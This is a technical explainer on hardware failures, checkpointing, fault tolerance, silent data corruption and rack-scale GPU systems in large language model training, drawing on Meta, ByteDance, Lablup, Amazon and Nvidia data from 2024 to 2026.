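Meta measured 430 trillion operations per second per chip on 8,192 chips, or 43% utilisation. On 16,384 chips the rate fell to 400 trillion, or 41%, because Meta kept the batch the same size. Each copy of the model then had 16 sequences per step instead of 32, so the pipeline spent more time filling and emptying. If each chip held eight pieces of the model, the ratio of idle to working time would rise from about 6% to 12%, which would slow each chip by 5%. The measured drop in speed was 7%.

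For about the last 800 billion tokens, Meta lengthened the sequences in stages from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. At the full length, 16 groups of chips shared each sequence, only eight copies of the model ran at once, and utilisation was 38%.

Throughput also varied by 1–2% over the day, because the chips adjust their voltage and clock speed in the midday heat. Synchronous training makes power demand uneven too. When the chips wait for a checkpoint or for data from one another, they all draw less power at once, then resume together. Meta saw power demand across the data centre swing by tens of megawatts, which strained the limits of the power grid. The 16,384 GPUs can draw 11.5 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling.

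### What interrupted the run

Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected. It had planned the other 47 to make upgrades or change settings or data.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17% |
| Other GPU problems, including on-chip memory and cooling | 48 | 11% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
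| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5% |
| Unexplained communication timeouts and outside services | 9 | 2% |

These shares come from Meta's counts, which add up to 419. Meta's own percentages are lower, both for faulty GPUs (30.1%, compared with 35% from the counts) and for all GPU problems (58.7%, compared with 64%). Six of the GPU problems were silent data corruption.

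A GPU was more than 30 times as likely to interrupt the run as one of the central processors in the same servers. Each server had two central processors, so the job used about 4,100 of them, and only two caused an interruption.

Some failures were difficult to locate. When an NVLink connection breaks, the chips may wait for data without reporting an error. Meta's software therefore watched for stalls in the communication between chips, stopped the job when it detected one, and kept a log of recent messages to help locate the fault. It also ranked suspiciously slow exchanges, which helped the engineers find chips that still worked but ran slowly.

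Only three of the interruptions needed significant manual work, and automation handled the rest. Meta reports effective training time above 90%. If that applied to these 54 days, the run lost less than 130 of 1,296 hours, or an average of under 17 minutes per interruption, including time spent repeating work.

### How failures scale

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. With 16,384 chips running, that is about one interruption per 2,110 chip-days, or 5.8 chip-years. This includes failures of switches, servers and software, so it is not the lifetime of a GPU. The true figure is lower if Meta used fewer chips for part of the period.

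For a whole job, this rate gives:

mean time between failures ≈ 50,700 hours ÷ number of chips

If failures are independent and their rate is constant, the chance of running for a time t without one is e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time between failures.

| Chips in the job | Mean time between failures | Chance of a full day without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 264 days | 99.6% |
| 504 | 4.2 days | 79% |
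| 4,096 | 12.4 hours | 14% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 0.04% |

Real failures are not fully independent. A broken switch can cut off a whole rack, and a software bug can stop a job even when all its chips work. *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), a study of Meta's research clusters, describes networking as having a large "blast-radius" because one fault causes errors in many places. Counting each of those errors as a separate failure would make the hardware look less reliable than it is.

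Some machines also fail repeatedly. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, examined ten GPU failures with a clear time and location. One server accounted for three of them, and another failed twice on the same day. Three of the ten happened in the first two hours of a session, when a constant failure rate would produce only about 4% of failures. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that restarting on a machine that has just failed is riskier than the formula implies. Removing such machines can improve reliability without changing the number of chips.

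### How often to save

John Young derived a simple rule for the best interval between checkpoints in 1974, and John Daly refined it in 2006.

Suppose each checkpoint pauses training for a time δ and the interval between checkpoints is T. Saving then costs a fraction δ ÷ T of the run. A failure at a random moment destroys half an interval of work on average, and one occurs every M hours, so repeated work costs T ÷ 2M. The total is

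fraction lost ≈ δ ÷ T + T ÷ 2M

Lengthening T reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

best T = √(2 × δ × M)

For Llama 3 405B, the mean time between failures, M, was 3.1 hours, or 11,135 seconds. If each checkpoint pauses training for 30 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 30 × 11,135) = 817 seconds, just under 14 minutes. Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would then each take 3.7% of the run's time. With hourly checkpoints, the two together would take 17%.

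| Pause per checkpoint | Best interval | Lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 4 minutes | 2.1% |
| 30 seconds | 14 minutes | 7.3% |
| 2 minutes | 27 minutes | 14.7% |

The shortest pause in the table is the time Meta's storage would need to write 5 terabytes at its sustained speed. Many systems shorten the pause further by copying the state to the server's ordinary memory, then writing it to storage while training continues.

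Restarting adds a loss that doesn't depend on the interval. If each restart takes ten minutes, a job with Meta's failure rate loses a further 5.4% of its time. With 30-second pauses as well, the total loss would be 12.7%, which is more than Meta's reported effective training time allows, so its pauses or restarts must have been shorter.

If a cluster has four times as many chips and each checkpoint pauses training for the same time, the best interval between checkpoints halves and the share of time lost to saving and repeated work doubles. The share lost to restarts quadruples, so fast recovery matters more as clusters grow.

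The rule assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment and that the interval is much shorter than the time between failures. Its inputs need not be precise, because an interval twice as long as the best one increases the loss by only a quarter, and one three times as long by two thirds.

### A cluster of 504 chips

Lablup makes the software that scheduled jobs on the 504-GPU cluster, which five companies operated together in South Korea. In late 2025 the companies used the cluster to train Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters. The cluster's GPUs were B200s, from the generation after Hopper. Sixty of its 63 servers trained the model, and three were spares.

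The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days. At Meta's failure rate per chip, it would have had 13, so the difference could easily be chance. Five failures were NVLink errors, two were memory errors, and in two more, GPUs disconnected from their servers. Two machines became unreachable, one GPU stopped executing properly, and the other five cases included machines that had slowed down. Memory errors made up a smaller share than in Meta's record, but 17 failures are too few to conclude much from that.

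Counting abnormal ends of training runs instead of hardware failures gives a worse result. Runs ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours of training, or once every 56 hours, while Meta's rate would predict once every 106 hours for the 480 chips in use. Operators probably stopped some of these runs deliberately, which would make the cluster look less reliable than it was.

Failures rarely came with advance warning. Lablup compared hundreds of measurements from each failing server with those from healthy ones, and no single measurement gave a consistent signal. One GPU had accumulated 254 memory repairs, all for errors the hardware could correct itself. NVIDIA advises ignoring such errors, but the server eventually stopped recognising the GPU, and the operators replaced it.

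*From Detection to Recovery* also applies the Young–Daly rule for how often to save checkpoints. Each checkpoint paused training for about 18 seconds, so with 56 hours between failures the best interval was 45 minutes. For most of the run the actual interval was 134 minutes, and saving and repeated work took up 2.2% of training time instead of 1.3%. In the final phase the operators saved every 82 minutes, which lowered the share to 1.8%, within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum for that phase.

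Recovery took much longer than saving. Loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average, and each abnormal ending lost about an hour of work. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when the software restarted the job automatically, compared with 3.3 hours when people did it. However, only four of the twelve series of automatic restarts succeeded. One series failed 30 times in a row because restarting could not fix the underlying problem. Another waited hours because the operators had not renewed the software licences after replacing hardware, which left fewer than the required 60 servers.

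Some problems appeared only at full size. Tests on two to four servers had shown no difficulty, but starting the job on 60 servers at first took more than eight hours. The servers were overloading the storage system because each one requested many small pieces of data. Reorganising the files and adjusting the storage cut the start-up time to under eight minutes.

Slow recovery takes up less of the schedule on a small cluster because failures are less frequent. A downtime of 1.9 hours takes up about 3% of the schedule when there is a failure every 56 hours, but it would take up 38% with a failure after every 3.1 hours of training, as on Meta's 16,384 chips.

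## Training on 100,000 chips, 2024 to 2025

After Llama 3, the largest clusters grew about sixfold. xAI, which develops the Grok models, built one with 100,000 GPUs, and Meta connected a similar number. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes what Meta learned from a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs and a short test on 98,000 H100s.

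### Interruptions on 32,000 GPUs

The job on 32,000 GPUs had an effective training time of 95–97%. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or one every two and a half hours if each server had eight GPUs. Each interruption therefore took up about five to eight minutes of training time, compared with up to 17 minutes for Llama 3 405B.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
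| PCIe devices (parts on the server's internal connections) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
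| Other | 20 | 2.9% |

Interruptions per chip were about 40% less frequent than in Llama 3 405B's training run. Faulty GPU computation, formerly the top cause, fell to about an eighth of its earlier rate per chip after Meta fixed specific faults and began removing suspicious GPUs quickly. Memory faults also became about a fifth less frequent, and they are now the top cause in the table only because GPU faults fell much more. PCIe problems had been negligible in the earlier run. Some of the later ones came from a firmware bug that left drives unable to accept new data.

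### One cluster in several buildings

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs more than one data centre building, and Meta's test used four. Within each building, Meta groups the racks into zones. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) compares the latency, or delay, between GPUs at different distances.

| Location of the two GPUs | Latency relative to the same rack |
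|---|---|
| Different racks in one zone | 7 times |
| Different zones in one building | 15 times |
| Different buildings | 30 times |

Most of the extra delay comes from additional switches and longer cables. Between zones and between buildings, the network can also carry only 1/2.8 of the traffic that the GPUs could send at full speed. The equivalent fraction in the Llama 3 cluster was 1/7.

These delays determine which parts of the model can be far apart. Tensor parallelism stays on the fastest links, as it did for Llama 3, while pipeline stages can be in different racks or zones. Data parallelism tolerates distance best, so Meta keeps each complete copy of the model (a replica) within one zone or building, and only the gradient exchange between replicas has to cross between buildings.

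Even this exchange needed new software. To keep a link busy, the sender must have enough data in transit to cover the delay, so 30 times the delay requires 30 times as much data. Nvidia's standard communication library, NCCL, copies data in small pieces through a temporary buffer, which limits how much can be in transit. Meta's version sends data directly from one GPU's memory to another's. It also sets a separate limit for each distance, because too much data in transit would congest the switches. According to Si and colleagues, the new software shortened training steps for Llama 4 by up to 12%.

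### A failure every 18 minutes

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and that a synchronous restart would take up to 10 of them. That leaves eight minutes of training in every 18:

(18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 44%

This leaves out the work that a run has to repeat after each failure, so the true figure would be lower.

If a restarting job returns all its GPUs to the scheduler and requests a new set, it can wait five minutes, though keeping a few spares ready avoids most of that wait. Connecting the GPUs takes 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000, even with Meta's faster start-up software. Starting the programs and loading the checkpoint takes about the same time for any number of GPUs. The first training step can then last several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and load data.

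The 18-minute estimate is hard to reconcile with Meta's other data. At the failure rate measured on 32,000 GPUs, a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes, and at Llama 3's rate it would fail about every 30 minutes. The paper attributes its estimate to production data but does not explain the difference. If a run failed every 50 minutes and took 10 minutes to restart, its effective training time would be 80%.

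### Letting one replica fail

Meta's remedy was to let the rest of the run continue when one replica fails. In the 98,000-GPU test, twelve replicas, each with 8,192 GPUs, trained the same model of several trillion parameters. If a GPU breaks, its replica goes offline for repair and the other eleven keep training.

For this to work, replicas must be able to leave and rejoin the gradient exchange. Matching GPUs in the twelve replicas form a ring. Each GPU receives gradients from one neighbour, adds its own and passes the sum to the next. If a GPU does not respond for 60 seconds, the others form a new ring without it. NCCL fixes which GPUs take part at the start, so Meta wrote its own exchange software. The servers' CPUs manage the connections and the GPUs transfer the data. The software's speed was close to NCCL's.

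A failure can happen during an exchange, when only some GPUs have the complete sum. The GPUs in each replica therefore check with a lead GPU before they update any parameters. If all have finished the exchange, they apply the update. Otherwise they discard the gradients and repeat the step. If one replica moves on while another repeats the step, the slower one catches up in the same way as a repaired replica.

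Suppose a repaired replica returns as the others begin step 100. While they compute their gradients for that step, it copies the parameters and optimiser state from the end of step 99 directly from healthy GPUs. It has not processed any text, so it contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the sum unchanged. It then receives the same sum as the others and applies it to the same starting state, so all twelve replicas have identical parameters and begin step 101 together. If the copying takes less than one step, no replica has to wait.

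The returning replica resumes its share of the training data where it stopped, so the run neither skips nor repeats text. Because healthy replicas hold the latest state, the run needs to save a checkpoint to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. A synchronous run that failed every 18 minutes would usually break down before the next checkpoint.

Smaller replicas would reduce the capacity lost to each failure, but every replica needs enough memory for the model's full training state. Meta chose 10 to 20 replicas and moved part of the optimiser's state to the servers' ordinary memory.

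To test the system, the engineers shut down one replica. The others stopped for about three minutes, then continued at their normal speed per GPU. When the replica returned, the others lost about another 100 seconds, for a total of 4.7 minutes. A system that smooths changes in power demand caused 45 seconds of the delay, and a software bug caused another 45. Meta has since found solutions for both, which should reduce the total to about three minutes, but it had not repeated the test when it published the paper.

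Salpekar and colleagues use the three-minute figure to calculate the effective training time. In each 18-minute period, all twelve replicas train for eight minutes, eleven train for seven, and the run stands still for three:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

The paper prints 11/18 in this formula, but only 11/12 gives 80%. With the measured 4.7 minutes, the result would be 72%. If failures came every 50 minutes, three-minute stalls would give 93%, compared with 80% for synchronous restarts, so the benefit depends heavily on the failure rate.

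*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving groups of GPUs overlapping slices of the data, so that other groups can supply a failed group's gradients. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, training finished 40–50% sooner than with traditional replication. However, the method needs two to three times the computation, a large overhead when Meta expects to lose only a fifth of its time.

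### The effect on the trained model

When a replica is missing, each step averages gradients from less text. Meta could run only one short test at full size, so it used 256 GPUs to study how missing replicas affect model quality. It trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens and began removing replicas after the first 200 billion. In the harshest setting, three replicas were missing for 8,000 of every 11,000 steps.

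The loss fluctuated more when replicas were missing, but the final loss and the results on coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text were indistinguishable from those of an undisturbed run. Scaling the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy replicas made the fluctuations smaller. With eleven of twelve replicas healthy, this lowers the learning rate by about 4%.

The experiment is good evidence that training tolerates missing data for long periods, but weaker evidence that it tolerates frequent departures and returns. At full size, a failure every 18 minutes would mean one every 54 steps, while the harshest setting had two in 11,000 steps. The small runs also used about 1/4,000 of Llama 3 405B's training compute, and some problems appear only in large models, as PaLM's loss spikes did. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation is questionable but point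 out that almost no developer can afford repeated experiments at full size.

### ByteDance's faster restarts

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, kept synchronous training and worked on making restarts fast. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 97% effective training time in a three-month run that trained a model with more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 Hopper GPUs.

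The company's system, ByteRobust, removes suspect machines before anyone knows exactly what is wrong. When a job hangs, the software checks which function each process is running. Healthy processes are mostly running the same one, so the software looks for outliers and removes the whole group of machines they have in common, often a pipeline. In a 9,600-GPU job, this can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty, but that wastes less GPU time than leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a search.

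ByteRobust replaces removed machines with spares that already have the software loaded. It estimates from past failures how many machines are likely to fail together and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, or four for a job with 1,024 machines. At every step, each GPU copies its state to a machine outside its own parallel groups, so removing a group does not destroy both copies. In tests, the copying slowed training by less than 1%.

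Engineers also interrupt runs themselves. Over three months, 17% of the incidents in ByteDance's training jobs were restarts to change code or data. ByteRobust delays non-urgent changes for up to 24 hours so that it can apply them if a failure forces a restart anyway. If a job keeps failing after the usual hardware tests and a retry, the system undoes the latest code change. New code seems to be a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models. ByteRobust resolved 125 incidents in one month of training such a model, compared with 175 in the three-month run. Wan and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the model's many custom optimisations.

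These methods would probably not be enough at Meta's scale. Connecting 98,000 GPUs takes about 200 seconds, so a synchronous restart every 18 minutes would take up 19% of the time, even if everything else were instant.

### Silent data corruption

Some faulty chips keep working but calculate wrongly. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces such permanent faults to ageing, weak parts that fail early, and manufacturing defects that factory tests miss. For example, a damaged transistor or connection may pass its signal slightly too late for the clock tick, so the circuit records the wrong bit. Whether this happens can depend on the temperature, the voltage, the clock speed and the numbers in the calculation, so a chip can pass a test and still make errors in training.

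The damage depends on which bit is wrong. An error in the mantissa changes a number slightly, while one in the exponent can turn 3.141 into 3,248. The gradient exchange then spreads the error to every copy of the model.

In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. They belonged to a single expert in one layer of a model with 2 trillion parameters. The engineers worked out which server held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

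Silent data corruption interrupted Llama 3 405B's training six times, or once every nine days. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to Tyagi and colleagues. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical errors, roughly one every two days, but all of them came from seven servers. These figures include only detected errors.

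Finding the faulty machine can take days. Meta now runs the same short training computation several times on individual servers, with settings that should give identical results, and looks for differences. When every other test fails to find the fault, ByteDance arranges the machines in a grid and replays a reduced version of the job on each row, then on each column. The faulty machine is where the failing row and column cross. This works only if the error recurs. Wan and colleagues once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines, and they report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of cases.

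### Which errors harm training

For *LLM-PRISM*, researchers at Nvidia and two universities simulated defects in the circuit design of the H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They kept the patterns that the chip's own checks would miss and reproduced them while training GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Each of the 7,664 complete runs used 16 GPUs, one of which was faulty. The researchers varied the number format, how often the fault occurred, when it began and which calculation it affected.

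Between 57% and 76% of the runs in each group ended with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free result. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The smaller model gave these results:

| Format | Quality unchanged | Quality changed | Training crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

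FP8 runs crashed most often, so Tyagi and colleagues' description of FP8 as the most resilient format is true only of the runs that survived. They attribute the pattern to the narrower numerical range of lower-precision formats. That explanation cannot account for the BF16 results, because BF16 has a much wider range than FP16.

Faults that occurred in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity, while faults in 5% or more could cause damage. Early faults did more harm than late ones. Errors in the gradients of the parameters mostly did little harm, because the chips average these gradients and the optimiser smooths them over several steps. Errors in a layer's output, or in the gradients passed back between layers, reach other calculations before any averaging, and at high fault rates they crashed about 60% of runs.

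A common safeguard skips an update when the loss becomes NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). In FP16 this kept many runs from crashing, but it cannot detect an incorrect value that is still a valid number. A normal loss curve does not rule out damage either, since some models with almost normal perplexity did worse than fault-free models on two language tests.

The percentages depend on the faults and rates the researchers chose, so they do not show how often real faults ruin training. The models were also tiny, but evidence from real faulty hardware is broadly similar. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on machines that a cloud provider had removed from service. Most errors were small, but they could lead to different final parameters and sometimes caused loss spikes. Faulty hardware is therefore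 another possible cause of the spikes that puzzled engineers in 2022.

Newer methods try to catch errors during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that flags suspicious updates and recomputes the latest step, which worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 71% of artificial errors in one small model's forward pass and 63% in another's, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps. It caught just over 40% of errors that affected only ten values; Meta's case involved 32 parameters.

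### Slow hardware

A part that slows down without failing can also delay the whole run, because synchronous training goes at the speed of the slowest chip. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes such machines at Amazon. One GPU at 50°C ran at 1.93 gigahertz, while another at 77°C had lowered its clock to 1.38 gigahertz to prevent heat damage. Calculations limited by clock speed take 40% longer at the lower rate.

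Network faults can be just as hard to see. If a GPU's network adapter fails, NCCL sends that GPU's traffic through another GPU's adapter without raising a hardware alert. The job continues, but the second adapter now carries twice the traffic. In one case at Amazon, this lengthened each training step from 8.4 to 8.7 seconds. Short tests miss such problems because the connection still works.

Amazon's monitoring software compares each machine's temperature, clock speed, power and network traffic with those of the others in the job. If a machine slows training by about 10%, the operators wait until the next checkpoint to act. If it slows training by 20% or more, they replace it immediately. Suspect machines run a test workload for one or two hours before they can return. After Amazon introduced the system, the average step fell from 17 seconds to 10. However, utilisation was 17% with all the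 improvements, compared with 41% for Llama 3 405B. A better-tuned cluster would probably gain less.

To find a slow GPU, Meta looks for the one that spends the least time in communication. A slow GPU reaches each exchange last, so it waits the least.

*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) found that stragglers, the slow workers that others must wait for, slowed 42.5% of the jobs it traced in a production cluster and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. According to *From Detection to Recovery*, that study mainly blamed uneven work, such as pipeline stages of unequal length, and pauses while software cleared memory. In jobs that ran more than three times slower than they should have, however, fewer than 3% of the workers caused the slowdown, which suggests faulty or badly configured servers.

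Network slowdowns can last through many training steps. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by congestion, or more than 200 of Meta's 20-second steps. The paper's software measures the links during training and reroutes traffic around slow ones. In simulations with degraded links, it made training up to five times as fast, but the researchers tested the complete system on only eight GPUs.

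## Rack-scale systems from Blackwell to Rubin, 2025 to 2026

From the V100 to the H200, Nvidia's standard servers joined eight chips with its fastest links. With Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, Nvidia extended those links to 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack. Rubin, which followed in 2026, also links 72 chips per rack.

A Blackwell chip consists of two pieces of silicon that exchange data at 10 terabytes per second, which lets software treat them as one GPU. Nvidia sells it as the B200 in eight-chip servers and as the GB200 in rack-scale systems. Blackwell Ultra, sold as the B300 and GB300, has more memory and does 4-bit arithmetic faster.

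The Blackwell bandwidth and power figures below come from NVIDIA's comparison of its recent chips, and the Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's product page as of October 2026. NVIDIA lists 16-bit speeds with sparsity for the GB200 and GB300 racks, so the table halves them. The GB300's usable memory figure comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Link bandwidth per chip, both directions | Scale-up domain | Power |
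|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 186 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 2,500 | 1,800 GB/s | 72 chips (8 for the B200) | 1,200 W maximum |
| GB300 | 278 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 2,500 | 1,800 GB/s | 72 chips (8 for the B300) | 1,400 W maximum |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 19,200 GB/s | 4,000 | 3,000 GB/s | 72 chips (8 in some servers) | – |

The GB200 has 2.5 times the 16-bit speed of the H100, 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and twice the link bandwidth. Memory bandwidth therefore grew almost as fast as arithmetic speed, which it had not done from the A100 to the H100. Rubin has 2.4 times Blackwell's memory bandwidth but only 1.6 times its 16-bit speed, so 16-bit training should spend less time waiting for memory.

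From Blackwell to Rubin, 8-bit speed grew much more than 16-bit speed, rising from 5,000 to 17,500 trillion operations per second. One Rubin chip therefore counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents, a unit based on 8-bit speed, although it is only four times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit formats. For a developer that trains in BF16, the unit overstates Rubin's speed by more than a factor of two.

Nvidia's page gives no power limit for a Rubin chip, but it lists 40,000 of them for a 100-megawatt data centre. That works out to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by everything else in the building.

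Other makers chose various sizes for the scale-up domain. Google kept its pods in the thousands, with up to 9,216 chips in a pod of its TPU v7 (Ironwood). Amazon joins 64 of its Trainium2 chips or up to 144 of its Trainium3 chips, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. AMD's Helios rack has 72 chips, like Nvidia's. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists 432 GB of memory, 23,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 3,600 GB/s of link bandwidth for each Helios chip. On paper, all three figures are higher than Rubin's.

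### Rubin's revised specifications and first shipments

Between 1 and 11 September 2026, Nvidia lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth figure on its website from 22,000 to 19,200 GB/s and its link bandwidth figure from 3,600 to 3,000 GB/s, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The company did not announce or explain the change. The memory target had been 13,000 GB/s in early 2025, so the cut reversed only part of a later increase.

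Hardwareluxx repeats an unconfirmed claim that Nvidia had to slow the links from 56 to 47 gigahertz because the electrical signals were not clean enough at the higher frequency. This is consistent with the drop in bandwidth, since both figures fell by about a sixth. The lower speed also makes the connectors and cables easier to build.

Rubin was shipping in volume by the end of 2026. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports nearly $20 billion of Rubin revenue in the quarter to 25 October, with racks already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud. In mid-November the server maker ASUS (2026) announced that it was increasing shipments. On 1 December an Nvidia vice-president said total shipments exceeded 1,000 racks a month, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. A thousand racks contain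 72,000 chips, equivalent to about 640,000 H100s, or 39 times the capacity Meta used for Llama 3 405B. However, shipped racks still need a building, power and cooling before they can train a model.

*Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) describes a rumour that Nvidia had postponed its next rack design, the Kyber NVL144, from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not address the rumour. The number in a rack's name does not reliably show how many chips the rack holds. For example, notes by the researcher Lockwood list the current Rubin rack as NVL144, the name Nvidia used before it settled on NVL72.

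### Inside the rack

A GB200 rack has nine NVLink switches and 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, according to Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 SuperCluster* (2025). Any GPU can reach any other through a single switch, while Google's pods relay data from chip to chip.

Nvidia connects the GPUs to the switches with copper cables, which carry high-speed signals only over short distances, so all 72 GPUs have to sit close together. Lockwood counts about 5,000 cables in one rack, totaling two miles.

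Packing the chips so tightly concentrates their heat. The 16 H100s in one of Meta's Llama 3 racks could draw 11 kilowatts, while the 72 chips in a GB300 rack can draw 101. Nvidia cools the GB300 chips with liquid. The rack also stores some energy to smooth out power swings like those Meta saw during its Llama 3 run.

The network between racks is still slow. Each GB200 has a 400-gigabit network card, so it can send 50 GB/s to other racks, compared with 900 GB/s to chips in its own rack. The ratio is 18 to 1, twice that of Meta's H100 cluster. Faster network cards reduce it to 9 to 1 for the GB300 and about 7 to 1 for Rubin.

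### A model with 144 experts per layer

The larger domain helps most with mixture-of-experts models, because of the traffic to and from the experts. In a model with 60 mixture layers, each with 144 experts of 50 million parameters, the experts have 432 billion parameters in total. At 16 bytes per parameter, their training state takes up 6.9 terabytes.

Splitting about 6.9 terabytes across 72 GB200s puts 96 gigabytes on each chip, about half its memory. In an eight-chip server, each chip would have to hold 864 gigabytes, more than four times what a B200 has.

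An operator without a rack-scale system could spread the experts over nine eight-chip servers, also 72 chips in total. Suppose each token goes to eight experts per layer and all experts are equally likely to be chosen. Eight-ninths of the experts are outside the token's own server, so on average 7.1 copies of each token's activations cross the slow network per layer. If each copy has 8,192 16-bit values, it takes up 16,384 bytes.

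Every copy makes four trips per layer. In the forward pass, the activations travel to the expert and the result travels back, and in the backward pass the gradients make the same two trips. If each chip processes 16,384 tokens per step, the slow traffic per chip is

16,384 tokens × 7.1 copies × 16,384 bytes × 4 trips × 60 layers ≈ 458 gigabytes

Software can reduce this traffic by sending only one copy of a token to each server, even when several of the token's experts are there. A token's eight experts are in five other servers on average, so sending one copy per server lowers the traffic by about 30%.

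| Arrangement of the 72 chips | Expert traffic per chip | Network it uses | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine servers, one copy per expert | 458 GB | Scale-out, 50 GB/s | 9.2 s |
| Nine servers, one copy per server | 320 GB | Scale-out, 50 GB/s | 6.4 s |
| One rack | 508 GB | NVLink, 900 GB/s | 0.6 s |

If the model has 40 billion active parameters and the chips reach 40% utilisation, the arithmetic for one step takes 3.9 seconds. The expert traffic would take longer than that over the slow network, even with the better software. Inside the rack, it takes about a seventh as long as the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis credits the direct connection inside the GB200 rack for the rack's lead in serving large mixture-of-experts models.

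Some traffic still crosses the slow network between racks, because each rack holds one copy of the experts and the copies have to average their gradients once per step. With 6 billion expert parameters per chip, each chip transfers about 36 gigabytes. This takes about 0.7 seconds, much of which can overlap with the arithmetic.

Pipeline parallelism can also keep experts inside small servers. If engineers divide the 60 layers into ten stages of six layers, the experts for one stage need 86 gigabytes on each of eight chips, which a B200 can hold. Traffic between tokens and experts then stays within one server, and only data passing between stages crosses the slow network. However, chips sit idle for longer and more intermediate results must be stored. Such a model is therefore possible without a 72-chip rack, but the rack lets engineers use fewer pipeline stages.

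Nvidia's performance claims are consistent with a benefit from the larger domain, but they are projections. For a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, Nvidia expects about 32,800 GB200s to train four times as fast as 32,768 H100s. Higher peak speed in any one number format accounts for a factor of 2.5. For a model with 10 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens, Nvidia projects that training in one month would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as GB200s. Rubin's domain has the same number of chips as the GB200's, and Rubin's higher 8-bit speed alone would account for most of that gain.

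### How rack memory limits model size

An eight-chip H100 server has 0.64 terabytes of memory, a GB200 rack has 13.4, a GB300 rack about 20 and a Rubin rack 20.7. At 16 bytes per parameter, and with no memory set aside for activations, the H100 server could hold the training state for 40 billion parameters, the GB200 rack 840 billion and the Rubin rack 1.3 trillion. Larger models have to be split across several racks.

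A finished model needs much less memory than one in training. With 8-bit weights it takes one byte per parameter, so a GB200 rack could in principle hold 13 trillion parameters, minus the memory used for users' conversations. Developers have a reason to keep the whole model within one domain, because each new token the model writes has to pass through every layer in turn, and slow communication with experts in other servers would delay it at each layer.

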